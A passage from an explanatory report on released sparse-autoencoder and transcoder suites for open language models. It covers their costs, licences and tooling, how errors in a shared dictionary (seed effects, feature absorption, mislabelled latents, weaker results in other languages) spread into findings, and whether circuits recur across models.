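Storing 20 pebibytes of activations would cost about $450,000 a month at $20 per terabyte, which is close to the list price of ordinary cloud storage. A university could avoid most of this by running the model again whenever it needs activations. At that storage price, keeping the activations from one site costs about $2,300 a month, while regenerating them costs about $130. But Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them, presumably because Google pays much less than the list price for disk space.

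The university could train all the SAEs for one site together, discard the activations and move on to the next site. Running Gemma 2 afresh for each of the 204 sites would take about 7,700 GPU-hours, adding at most 17% to the estimate above. However, if a setting turned out to be wrong, the university would have to generate the activations again. Lieberum and colleagues valued being able to retrain SAEs at will, and they say that generating activations as needed makes more sense for someone who already knows which settings to use. Because they published their settings, later groups are closer to knowing which ones to use than Lieberum and colleagues were.

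Engineering is harder to price. Someone has to split wide SAEs across several processors, keep the processors supplied with data, and notice when one of 2,000 training runs has failed. Ten people wrote the Gemma Scope paper, and they built on an existing internal codebase. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai showed that a university group can do this work by making Llama Scope, which covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama Scope is smaller than Gemma Scope, and academics get much less credit for building a suite than for writing a paper that uses one. I would guess that most groups download a suite when one exists because of the skilled labour needed to build one, more than the computing bill.

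### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, for its Gemma 3 models. To build it, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and trained over a trillion parameters (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Google DeepMind believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory.

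*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers ten models: base and instruction-tuned versions at 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at the same three sites as before, plus transcoders. Both come in widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, each at two sparsity levels, and the transcoders also come in two designs. That makes 20 dictionaries per layer. The five model sizes have 188 layers in total, so the basic set for all ten models should contain about 7,500 dictionaries. Four layers in each model have a wider choice of dictionaries, including residual stream SAEs with a million latents.

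The first Gemma Scope covered only a few layers of one instruction-tuned model. Lieberum and colleagues had found that SAEs trained on the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned one, measured by how much they changed its predictions. For the later release, the team took each base model's SAE and trained it further on conversations, using public collections of user prompts and Gemma's own replies. Researchers studying behaviour that appears mainly in chat, such as refusing a harmful request, no longer have to rely on a dictionary made for a different version of the model.

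The second transcoder design adds a direct path from the layer's input x to its predicted output:

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

Part of an MLP layer's computation is close to linear, meaning that it roughly multiplies the input by a fixed matrix. W_skip can learn that part, which leaves the latents free to represent the rest. McDougall and colleagues report that these "skip transcoders" predict the layer's output better than ordinary transcoders with the same number of active latents. However, a researcher who reads only the latents will miss whatever passes through W_skip.

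Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262,000 latents, of which 30 to 60 are active, for most work on the features behind a behaviour. For circuit work, it suggests considering transcoders with only 16,000 latents, because tracing the links between latents takes a lot of computation in a large model.

### Why the cross-layer transcoders stop at 1 billion parameters

Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest model sizes, 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Researchers would like them for bigger models too, because a cross-layer transcoder can use one latent for a concept that persists through several layers, while separate transcoders tend to use a new latent at each layer. When McDougall and colleagues drew attribution graphs for a sample prompt with both kinds, the cross-layer version needed fewer latents to account for a given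 share of the influence on the output.

The difficulty is size. A latent in an ordinary transcoder needs one decoder vector, but a cross-layer latent needs one for every layer from its own onwards. A latent in the first layer therefore needs the most, a latent in the second needs one fewer, and so on. With the same number of latents in each of L layers, the number of decoder matrices is

L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1) / 2

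Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly quadruples the size of the decoder, and the longer vectors in larger models increase it further. The table shows the effect for 16,384 latents per layer, a number chosen for illustration.

| | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 62 |
| Numbers per token in the residual stream | 1,152 | 5,376 |
| Decoder matrices, separate transcoders | 26 | 62 |
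| Decoder matrices, cross-layer transcoder | 351 | 1,953 |
| Parameters, separate transcoders | 1.0 billion | 10.9 billion |
| Parameters, cross-layer transcoder | 7.1 billion | 177 billion |

The cross-layer transcoder for the larger model would have more than six times as many parameters as the model itself. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weight, its gradient and two running averages used by the optimiser. The transcoder would therefore need 2.8 terabytes, or 36 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting memory for the data. The version for the 1B model needs about 114 gigabytes, which fits on two of these processors.

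McDougall and colleagues reduced computation by skipping the multiplications for inactive latents. Since few latents are active at a time, computation then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. All the parameters still have to be stored, so the team split the decoder across many chips. They also saved time by building each multi-layer dictionary from the latents of single-layer dictionaries, leaving out near-duplicates, and then training it further.

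All ten models come with a crosscoder, a compromise that covers the residual stream at four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through, and so needs only ten decoder matrices. A crosscoder can show that a concept persists from one of these layers to another, but it doesn't imitate the MLP layers, so it can't replace them in an attribution graph. Users who want a full graph for the 4B, 12B or 27B model have to use the separate transcoders.

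### Other releases

*Qwen-Scope*, which Alibaba published in May 2026, is the newest large suite from a company. It covers seven models with 272 layers in total and has two SAEs for each layer, which makes 544 SAEs. The two largest models, with 30 and 35 billion parameters, are mixture-of-experts models that use only about 3 billion parameters for any one token. Alibaba trained the SAEs only on the residual stream, using its own private text. Qwen-Scope covers newer and somewhat larger models than Gemma Scope 2 but has fewer kinds of dictionary for each model.

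Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have released a counterpart for Gemma 4. Coverage of Qwen is growing faster, partly through smaller groups. *REINS-SAE* contains the SAEs from a 2026 conference paper on steering models towards refusal, and covers every layer of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed much of the Gemma Scope recipe for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, using 14 Nvidia H20 processors and a public collection of educational web pages. The team, from Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology, covered all three sites in every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models but only the first nine layers of the 8B model. In June 2026 the team promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

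Qwen3.8-27B seems to be the newest model with a dictionary for every layer. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, one person's project, covers all 64 layers. Its maker trained each SAE on 110 million tokens of programming text, about one-seventieth of the amount used for a typical Gemma Scope SAE. The SAEs were meant to help build a small model that speeds up the large one's output. A dictionary trained only on code will probably lack latents for much else, so it isn't a substitute for a general suite.

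The table lists the main releases. A dash means that users should check the licence in the repository.

| Release | Maker | Model | Coverage | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 SAEs, 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-2 small | Every layer | MIT |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | Three sites in every layer of 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | Several sites in every layer | — |
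| EleutherAI's SAEs, from 2024 | EleutherAI | Pythia and Llama 3 models | Varies by model | — |
| Goodfire's SAEs, 2025 | Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, instruction-tuned | One layer of each | — |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Three sites and transcoders in every layer | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream in every layer | Qwen's own |
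| REINS-SAE, 2026 | Authors of a conference paper | Qwen3.5 2B and 4B | Residual stream in every layer | — |
| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope, 2026 | An individual | Qwen3.8-27B | Every layer, code only | — |

The layers a dictionary covers limit what a researcher can do with it. Goodfire's SAE for the 70-billion-parameter Llama covers only one layer. A researcher can use it to look for a latent that responds to deception, for example, and to see what happens when that latent is switched off, but not to find which earlier latents activated it.

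### Licences

A dictionary's maker can license it separately from the model it describes. Gemma Scope has a Creative Commons licence (CC-BY-4.0) that lets anyone copy and adapt it, even commercially, as long as they give credit. Gemma 2 itself has Google's own, more restrictive licence. The dictionary is of little use without the model, so in practice a user has to comply with both licences.

Alibaba released the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, but gave the dictionaries its own, more restrictive licence. A notice on the *Qwen-Scope* page for the 30-billion-parameter model forbids using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research, or to produce harmful content, including content that violates "socialist core values". Anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses permission to use the tools, and the project's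 owner has the final say on what the notice means.

Disabling a latent to see what the model can no longer do interferes with its capabilities, although a university would normally do this for research. A company that wants to use the same latent in a product has more reason to worry. Researchers who plan to publish jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) would also benefit from reading the notice before choosing a suite.

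### SAELens, Neuronpedia and circuit-tracer

The published files are mostly large tables of numbers. Their layout varies by maker, and so do the inputs they require. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which tested 44 released SAEs in its main comparison, could feed activations directly into those from Gemma Scope but had to centre and rescale them first for OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. A researcher who misses such a step gets a list of active latents that looks plausible but is wrong.

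SAELens is an open-source library that downloads an SAE's weights and the settings they need once the user gives the name of the release and the SAE. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, includes a few lines of SAELens code for doing this. The library's catalogue also covers dictionaries from other makers. One of its pages, Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b*, lists the Qwen-Scope dictionaries by layer and shows where in the model each one attaches. SAELens can also train new SAEs. It does roughly for dictionaries what TransformerLens does for models, and it similarly makes the supported ones easier to choose.

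Neuronpedia is a website where people can look at latents without running anything themselves. Each latent has a page with the texts that activate it most and, often, a label written by a language model. For some models, visitors can enter their own text to see which latents respond, or strengthen a latent and read how the output changes. These tools need processors that someone has to pay for, so they aren't available for every release. Visitors can browse the latents on the site's *Qwen-Scope* page, but according to the page, searching by running new text through the model isn't enabled, and users can ask for it.

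Circuit-tracer is a library that draws attribution graphs on open-weight models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released it in 2025, working with Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. The library runs a prompt with transcoders in place of the MLP layers and holds fixed how much each attention head attends to each earlier token. This makes the direct effect of one latent on another linear, so the library can calculate it from the weights instead of running a separate experiment for every pair. It removes the links with little influence and displays the rest. The user can then change a latent's strength and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

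Circuit-tracer needs a transcoder for every layer, which rules out most of the releases in the table, including Qwen-Scope. Smaller groups have filled some of the gaps. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests 13 open-source transcoder sets for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. To trace circuits in a model without a released set, researchers first have to train a transcoder for every layer.

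## How errors in a shared dictionary enter the findings

Everyone who downloads a given Gemma Scope dictionary gets the same latents. If a latent is mislabeled, every study that relies on that label will repeat the mistake, and the studies will agree with one another. Agreement between papers that share a dictionary is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between papers that use separately trained ones.

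### How much agreement is worth

Suppose several groups want to know whether a model represents deception separately from fiction, and initially consider both answers equally likely. If it does, a dictionary has an 80% chance of containing a latent for deception alone. If it doesn't, the dictionary still has a 20% chance of containing a latent that looks like one. Each group has a 10% chance of misreading its dictionary, whether or not such a latent is there.

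A group will report a separate representation with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if there is one, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 if there isn't. One positive report therefore raises the probability from 50% to 74%. What further reports add depends on where the dictionaries came from:

| Papers that agree | All use one dictionary | Each uses its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 79% | 89% |
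| 5 | 80% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 80% | Over 99.9% |

With separate dictionaries, each report multiplies the odds by 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, so five reports give odds of 187 to 1. With a shared dictionary, further reports make it more certain that the groups have read the dictionary correctly, but they don't test whether the dictionary is right. The probability therefore never rises above 80%, a level that two reports with separate dictionaries already exceed.

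The last column assumes that separate dictionaries have independent errors. In practice the errors are not fully independent, because researchers train dictionaries by similar methods and often on similar text, so the true value lies somewhere between the columns. A second dictionary trained with a different random seed will expose an error caused by the first one's random initialization, but it will probably repeat an error caused by the sparsity penalty.

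### Choices that users inherit

The maker of a dictionary chooses its training text, width, sparsity, layer and site, the model version, and the random seed. Users can select from the published options but can't add to them without training a new dictionary.

Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on different parts of the Pile by replacing the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. The team attributes the Europarl result to the SAEs' training text, which was mostly English. The same dictionary would therefore be less accurate in a study of how Gemma handles Finnish than in a study of how it handles English.

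A dictionary's width affects what counts as one concept. A general latent in a narrow dictionary often splits into several specialised ones in a wider dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. The number of latents a paper finds for France therefore depends partly on the width of the dictionary it used. Lieberum and colleagues published dictionaries in six widths, from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, for one layer of the 2B model and one layer of the 9B model so that others could study this effect.

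SAEs for the residual stream leave roughly the same share of variance unexplained as those for attention and MLP outputs, but their errors harm the model's predictions more, because later layers get everything from the residual stream, whereas a single MLP layer contributes only a small part of it. Reconstruction error also varies with position in the text. On the middle layer of the 9B model, it starts near zero, rises quickly over the first few tokens, and for the residual stream keeps rising before it levels off. A dictionary that works well on a ten-word prompt may therefore be less accurate on a long conversation.

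Researchers often use base-model dictionaries on instruction-tuned models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of safety behaviour in different languages, does this with all 42 residual-stream layers of Gemma 2 9B, citing Gemma Scope's own transfer test as justification. That test used 1,024 responses from the tuned model. Base-model SAEs did almost as well as SAEs trained on the tuned model when judged by the tuned model's predictions, but the transfer looked less good when judged by unexplained variance.

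Lieberum and colleagues suggest that tuning may add some new chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. If so, the measure on which base SAEs do well is the least able to detect the features they lack, plausibly including refusal. The comparison was also easy for the base SAEs because the tuned-model SAEs had trained on ordinary documents with chat markers around them, so neither kind had trained on real conversations.

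The random seed has probably affected at least one result. In 2024 a team led by Nikita Balagansky matched latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, which would suggest that the same concepts persist from layer to layer, a question Lieberum and colleagues had listed as suitable for Gemma Scope. But Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the Google DeepMind team told them it had initialised every SAE in the suite with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the positive result probably depends on that shared seed.

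The likely reason is that latents stay somewhat similar to their starting values. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, observed that an SAE's loss levels off early in training, while its directions are still close to their random initial values. If latent 500 begins as the same vector in layers 10 and 11, the two latents may end up similar regardless of what the model computes. Concepts probably persist between layers to some extent, since the residual stream carries information forward, but researchers can't tell from Gemma Scope how much of the match is due to the model. Other teams that repeated the analysis on the same files would have found the same match.

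### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose, of EleutherAI, measured how much a dictionary depends on its random seed. They trained their own dictionaries, starting with two for an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired every latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. A pair counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both produced it, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

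Even by this lenient standard, the dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. Across nine dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared 30%.

Many of the unshared latents look sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The closest latent in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. A researcher with only the first dictionary would have no reason to doubt that the model has a feature for country names in case citations.

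These percentages don't apply directly to Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries, after longer training, and with an older design that penalizes the total strength of the latents. They didn't test JumpReLU, the design Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope, in which each latent has its own learned threshold.

A later paper, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests the problem is milder. The team trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. On average, about 75% did, but few latents were near that average. Many recurred in almost every dictionary, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 42%, because the model, site and width differ and the team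 compared only decoder directions.

The unstable latents had less effect on the model than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable latents. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The automatic labels for unstable latents mentioned word fragments in 38.9% of cases, against 11.3% for stable ones.

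Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different dictionaries occupy much the same region of activation space, even though the individual latents don't match. A claim about the region could therefore survive a change of seed even when a claim about an individual latent doesn't. The results suggest that the seed affects findings about common, important latents less than findings about rare ones. Findings about deception may be more sensitive to the seed, because deception is rare in ordinary text.

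### Absorption

Some faults come from the training objective, so changing the seed won't remove them. One is feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, in which a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The general latent should also be active on "lion", but sometimes it isn't.

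The sparsity penalty can stop a general latent from activating on some of the words it should cover. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular vectors, one for "starts with L" and one for the animal, and that each active latent adds a penalty of 0.1. With one latent for each vector, the SAE rebuilds the activation exactly, with a total penalty of 0.2. If the "lion" latent instead points along the sum of the two vectors, it can rebuild the activation alone, with a penalty of 0.1. Training favours the solution with the lower penalty, so the "starts with L" latent doesn't activate on "lion" but still activates on "lamp" and "letter".

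The gap is hard to notice because the texts that most activate the general latent all contain words that start with L, and its label will be correct for them. If a researcher switches off the general latent, the model may still identify L as the first letter of "lion", because the "lion" latent supplies the same information. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that the general latent has nothing to do with spelling.

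### Comparisons with random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good label score shows that a latent is real by training SAEs on models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained SAEs on both the original and the randomised models. A language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE. To score a label, they showed the language model texts with certain words marked and asked whether the marks showed where the latent was active.

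In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The scores differed more in the smallest models. As a control, the team gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so a word no longer had a consistent representation. The scores then fell to near chance.

This makes sense because a random network still produces a similar vector each time the word "lion" appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for it, and the label "the word lion" will be accurate. A high score shows that the label describes when the latent is active, but not that the model computed anything of interest. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured the variety of tokens on which a latent is active. In trained models, latents in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, while those in random models were mostly active on one or a few.

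Korznikov and colleagues studied the same problem using artificial data whose true directions they knew. They generated each vector of 100 numbers by adding about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so that a perfect dictionary was possible. In the more realistic version, the most common direction appeared in about 1 vector in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000.

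All four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none.

The percentages probably don't carry over to language models. Twenty active directions in a space of 100 dimensions are far more crowded than, for example, 60 in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, and the directions in the artificial data were unrelated to one another. But crowding can't fully explain the failures, since TopK succeeded completely in the simpler version. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs fairly well with mostly wrong latents, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that a dictionary is correct. Because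 the failing designs all missed the rare directions, three separately trained dictionaries could also all lack a latent for a rare concept that the model does represent.

For a test on real activations, the team trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B alongside versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random initial values:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
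| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the "partly random" SAEs could still learn a good deal. Training could move each of its decoder directions as long as the cosine similarity to the starting point stayed above 0.8, and a direction at that limit has a perpendicular component of 0.6 that training can set freely. The comparison mainly shows that these scores are a poor way to tell a good dictionary from a mediocre one.

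### Probes with and without a dictionary

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov, Heap and Korznikov used dictionaries trained for their tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead tested released dictionaries, mainly Gemma Scope for the 9B model, with Llama Scope as a check. Two of the paper's five authors had also worked on Gemma Scope.

They tested whether latents help with probing, which means training a simple classifier to read a property of a text from the model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The baselines applied five standard methods, including logistic regression, to the full activations.

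With enough methods and settings to try, some SAE probe is bound to win on some task by luck. To avoid this, the team selected methods as a practitioner would: for each task, they chose the best method on one set of examples, measured it on another, and checked whether including SAE probes among the options improved the result. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes made the average result slightly worse. SAE probes didn't help when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced either. Compared directly with logistic regression, they gave no advantage when some labels were wrong, and they did worse when the test examples differed in style or language from the training examples.

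One apparent success of SAE probes depended on weak baselines. The probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks when they used latents from only the last token, and on 19.6% when they could use latents from the whole text. That share dropped to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text.

Google DeepMind's own team has also reported a negative result on probing, but these results concern only one use of SAEs. An SAE discards some of the information that a probe needs to separate two classes, so probes on the full activations have an advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might help a probe only a little. The negative results count most against papers that present accurate classification by latents as evidence that a dictionary is good, without trying the same task on raw activations.

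### Labels

Labels are a second shared source of error, because most users first encounter a latent through its automatic label, often on Neuronpedia. The label can be wrong even when the latent itself is sound. Kantamneni and colleagues found a Gemma Scope latent that identified Italian subjects almost perfectly but had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

More often, a label is accurate only for the texts it came from. Another latent, labeled as responding to mentions of living rooms, distinguished English sentences containing the phrase "living room" from those without it with a score of 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5. On French translations, the score was 0.64. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French.

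*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* measured this problem in Gemma Scope 2. Serbian has two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, and a simple rule converts one into the other, so a sentence can change its appearance without changing a word. The study took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. It selected latents that were active on both the English original and a reworded Russian version and whose labels described a subject, such as "Olympic athletes". Then it counted how often they were silent on other versions of the same sentence:

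| Layer | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The selection partly explains the gap between English and Serbian, since every latent had to respond to English and Russian to be included, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two Serbian alphabets, because the selection used no Serbian text. At layer 53, latents failed to activate on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one. Labels from two different language models gave nearly the same ratio, but this agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. Both models labelled one latent "Olympic athletes", or something close to it, yet the latent didn't activate on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about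 a Polish skier.

Two features of the design may have increased the number of misses. The study looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a latent that was active only earlier in the sentence counted as silent. It also used dictionaries with about 16,000 latents, of which 10 to 20 are active, whereas Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page generally recommends wider ones with more active latents. The study reports that its measurements of how many latents languages share hold up at other settings, but the miss rates might not.

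It is also unclear whether the error comes from the dictionary or from Gemma. Gemma may represent Serbian Cyrillic less well because its training data contained less of it, or the SAE may have failed to learn directions that were rare in its own training text. In either case, anyone who relied on such a latent's label to screen text for violence would miss more of it in some languages than in others.

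### Changes in Gemma Scope 2

Partly in response to these problems, Google DeepMind changed its training method for Gemma Scope 2, mainly by adding Matryoshka training. An ordinary SAE is trained to rebuild each activation from all its latents. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to rebuild it from only the first part of its list of latents, then from a longer part, and so on. If the "starts with L" latent is in the first part and the "lion" latent comes later, the general latent still has to fire on "lion", because one stage of the scoring excludes the specific one. Google DeepMind says earlier work found that this kind of training reduces absorption.

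The release also includes extra copies of some dictionaries, which Google DeepMind trained with different seeds at four layers of each model, for one combination of width and sparsity. A researcher who finds an interesting latent in one of these dictionaries can check whether it recurs in the other copies without having to train any. At most layers, the researcher would have to train the extra copies.

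The technical paper reports reconstruction error, how often latents are active, and label scores, but not absorption or agreement between seeds. It lists as an open question whether Matryoshka training helps with feature splitting.

Independent tests of Matryoshka training on other dictionaries don't show a clear gain. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs for Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs, including Matryoshka, did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs were among the three designs that recovered 7–9% of the directions. They found a few more of the moderately common directions and missed some of the most common. Neither experiment measured absorption, the fault Matryoshka training is meant to fix, so it may still bring the improvement Google DeepMind expects. The Serbian study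 shows that labels in Gemma Scope 2 have limits, but it didn't compare them with the first release.

For a few models, researchers can also compare the official dictionary with an unofficial one. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* describes a set that participants in the MATS research programme trained with leftover computing time, covering every residual-stream layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. Its makers say they didn't tune the settings aggressively. A latent that appears in both the official and unofficial sets is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, though both sets could still share faults of the method.

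### Using a flawed dictionary to form hypotheses

Researchers who rely on released dictionaries can reply that they use them only for ideas. If a latent leads them to suspect that a model tracks some concept, they then intervene on the model and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. A bad latent will fail this test, so relying on it at first does little harm.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a Gemma Scope latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When the team read the mismatched sentences, they found that the labels were often wrong. Three language models, by majority vote, then judged about 25% of the dataset's labels to be wrong. This finding didn't depend on whether the latent was a true unit of Gemma's computation, because people could check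 the sentences themselves. The team first noticed the errors through the dictionary, but it wasn't necessary, since logistic regression revealed the same errors.

Errors in a shared dictionary are less likely to affect a finding when the final test doesn't depend on the dictionary. For example, researchers can use a dictionary to find errors in data, to look for the cause of a strange answer, or to choose a steering direction whose effects they then measure on new prompts. They can also test a hypothesis based on a latent by patching activations between prompts that differ in the concept. If the prediction holds, the evidence comes from the model's own activations.

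Interventions on the latent itself prove less. If strengthening it makes the model write about Paris, its direction affects what the model writes, however that direction was found, but this doesn't show that the model uses the direction as a unit. In the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, partly random SAEs matched fully trained ones at targeted edits, so a successful edit is weak evidence for the particular way a dictionary divides up the activations. A useful control is to try the same edit with a simpler direction, such as the difference in average activations between texts with and without the concept.

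The reply does not cover some common uses of dictionaries. The absence of a latent doesn't show that a model has no feature for deception, because dictionaries miss features, especially rare ones. The number of features found depends on the dictionary's width. Comparisons between layers may depend on the seed, as with Gemma 2. A monitor that raises an alarm when a latent is active will be used on many texts that nobody examines, so absorption or a change of language can make it fail unnoticed.

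Researchers can use an intervention to rule out a false hypothesis that came from a dictionary, but they can't test a hypothesis that nobody thought of. If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, its users are less likely to look for that concept. When most groups studying a model browse the same dictionary, they will tend to overlook the same things.

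## Whether a circuit found in one open model recurs in others

Two models can give the same answers but compute them differently. Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B all score 100% on the indirect object task in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), but the scores don't show whether they use the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. If they all do, the work on GPT-2 small also explains how these three models do the task; otherwise, it may explain only GPT-2 small. Researchers need access to the internals of both models to compare their circuits, so all the models in this section are open-weight.

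### What "the same circuit" could mean

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott explains why it is hard to say whether a circuit recurs in another model, using an invented case in which a researcher finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia 14M link adjectives to their nouns. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there would be no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to play the same role if the model were retrained from different random weights. A claim about other models therefore has to name some property that two circuits could share.

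Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five such properties, or "axes of correspondence". Several of the examples below involve induction heads. When a text contains A followed by B and later A again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and predicts that B will come next.

| Axis | Two circuits correspond if they | Example |
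|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do the same job | Disabling either one stops its model from naming the indirect object |
| Developmental | Form at a similar point in training | Induction heads form after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of many sizes |
| Positional | Sit at a similar depth | Both are halfway through their models, in layer 6 of 12 and layer 12 of 24 |
| Relational | Connect to other components in the same way | An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token |
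| Configurational | Have similar geometry | The weights of both lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott treats similarity on the functional axis as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and similarity on the other axes as further evidence. Two papers can therefore disagree about whether a circuit recurs simply because one compares what the circuits do and the other compares their positions.

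Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes on a very simple component, the head that attends from each token to the one before it. EleutherAI has released nine versions of some Pythia models, trained from different random seeds. Trott took all nine at four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and gave them ten English stories at 16 points in training. Each head's score was the average share of its attention that went to the preceding token:

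R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

Here A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head that always puts all its attention on the previous token scores 1.

In all 36 models, strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every model accounted for 95% of the variation in the top head's score over training. In larger models, the score began rising slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher level. The heads' position was less consistent than their timing. In the 14M models, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their depth varied even more between models of different sizes.

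Trott deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that findings that don't generalise between seeds of one small model are unlikely to generalise at all. The experiment measured only where heads attend and didn't disable any of them, so it didn't test the functional axis.

### Training time and size

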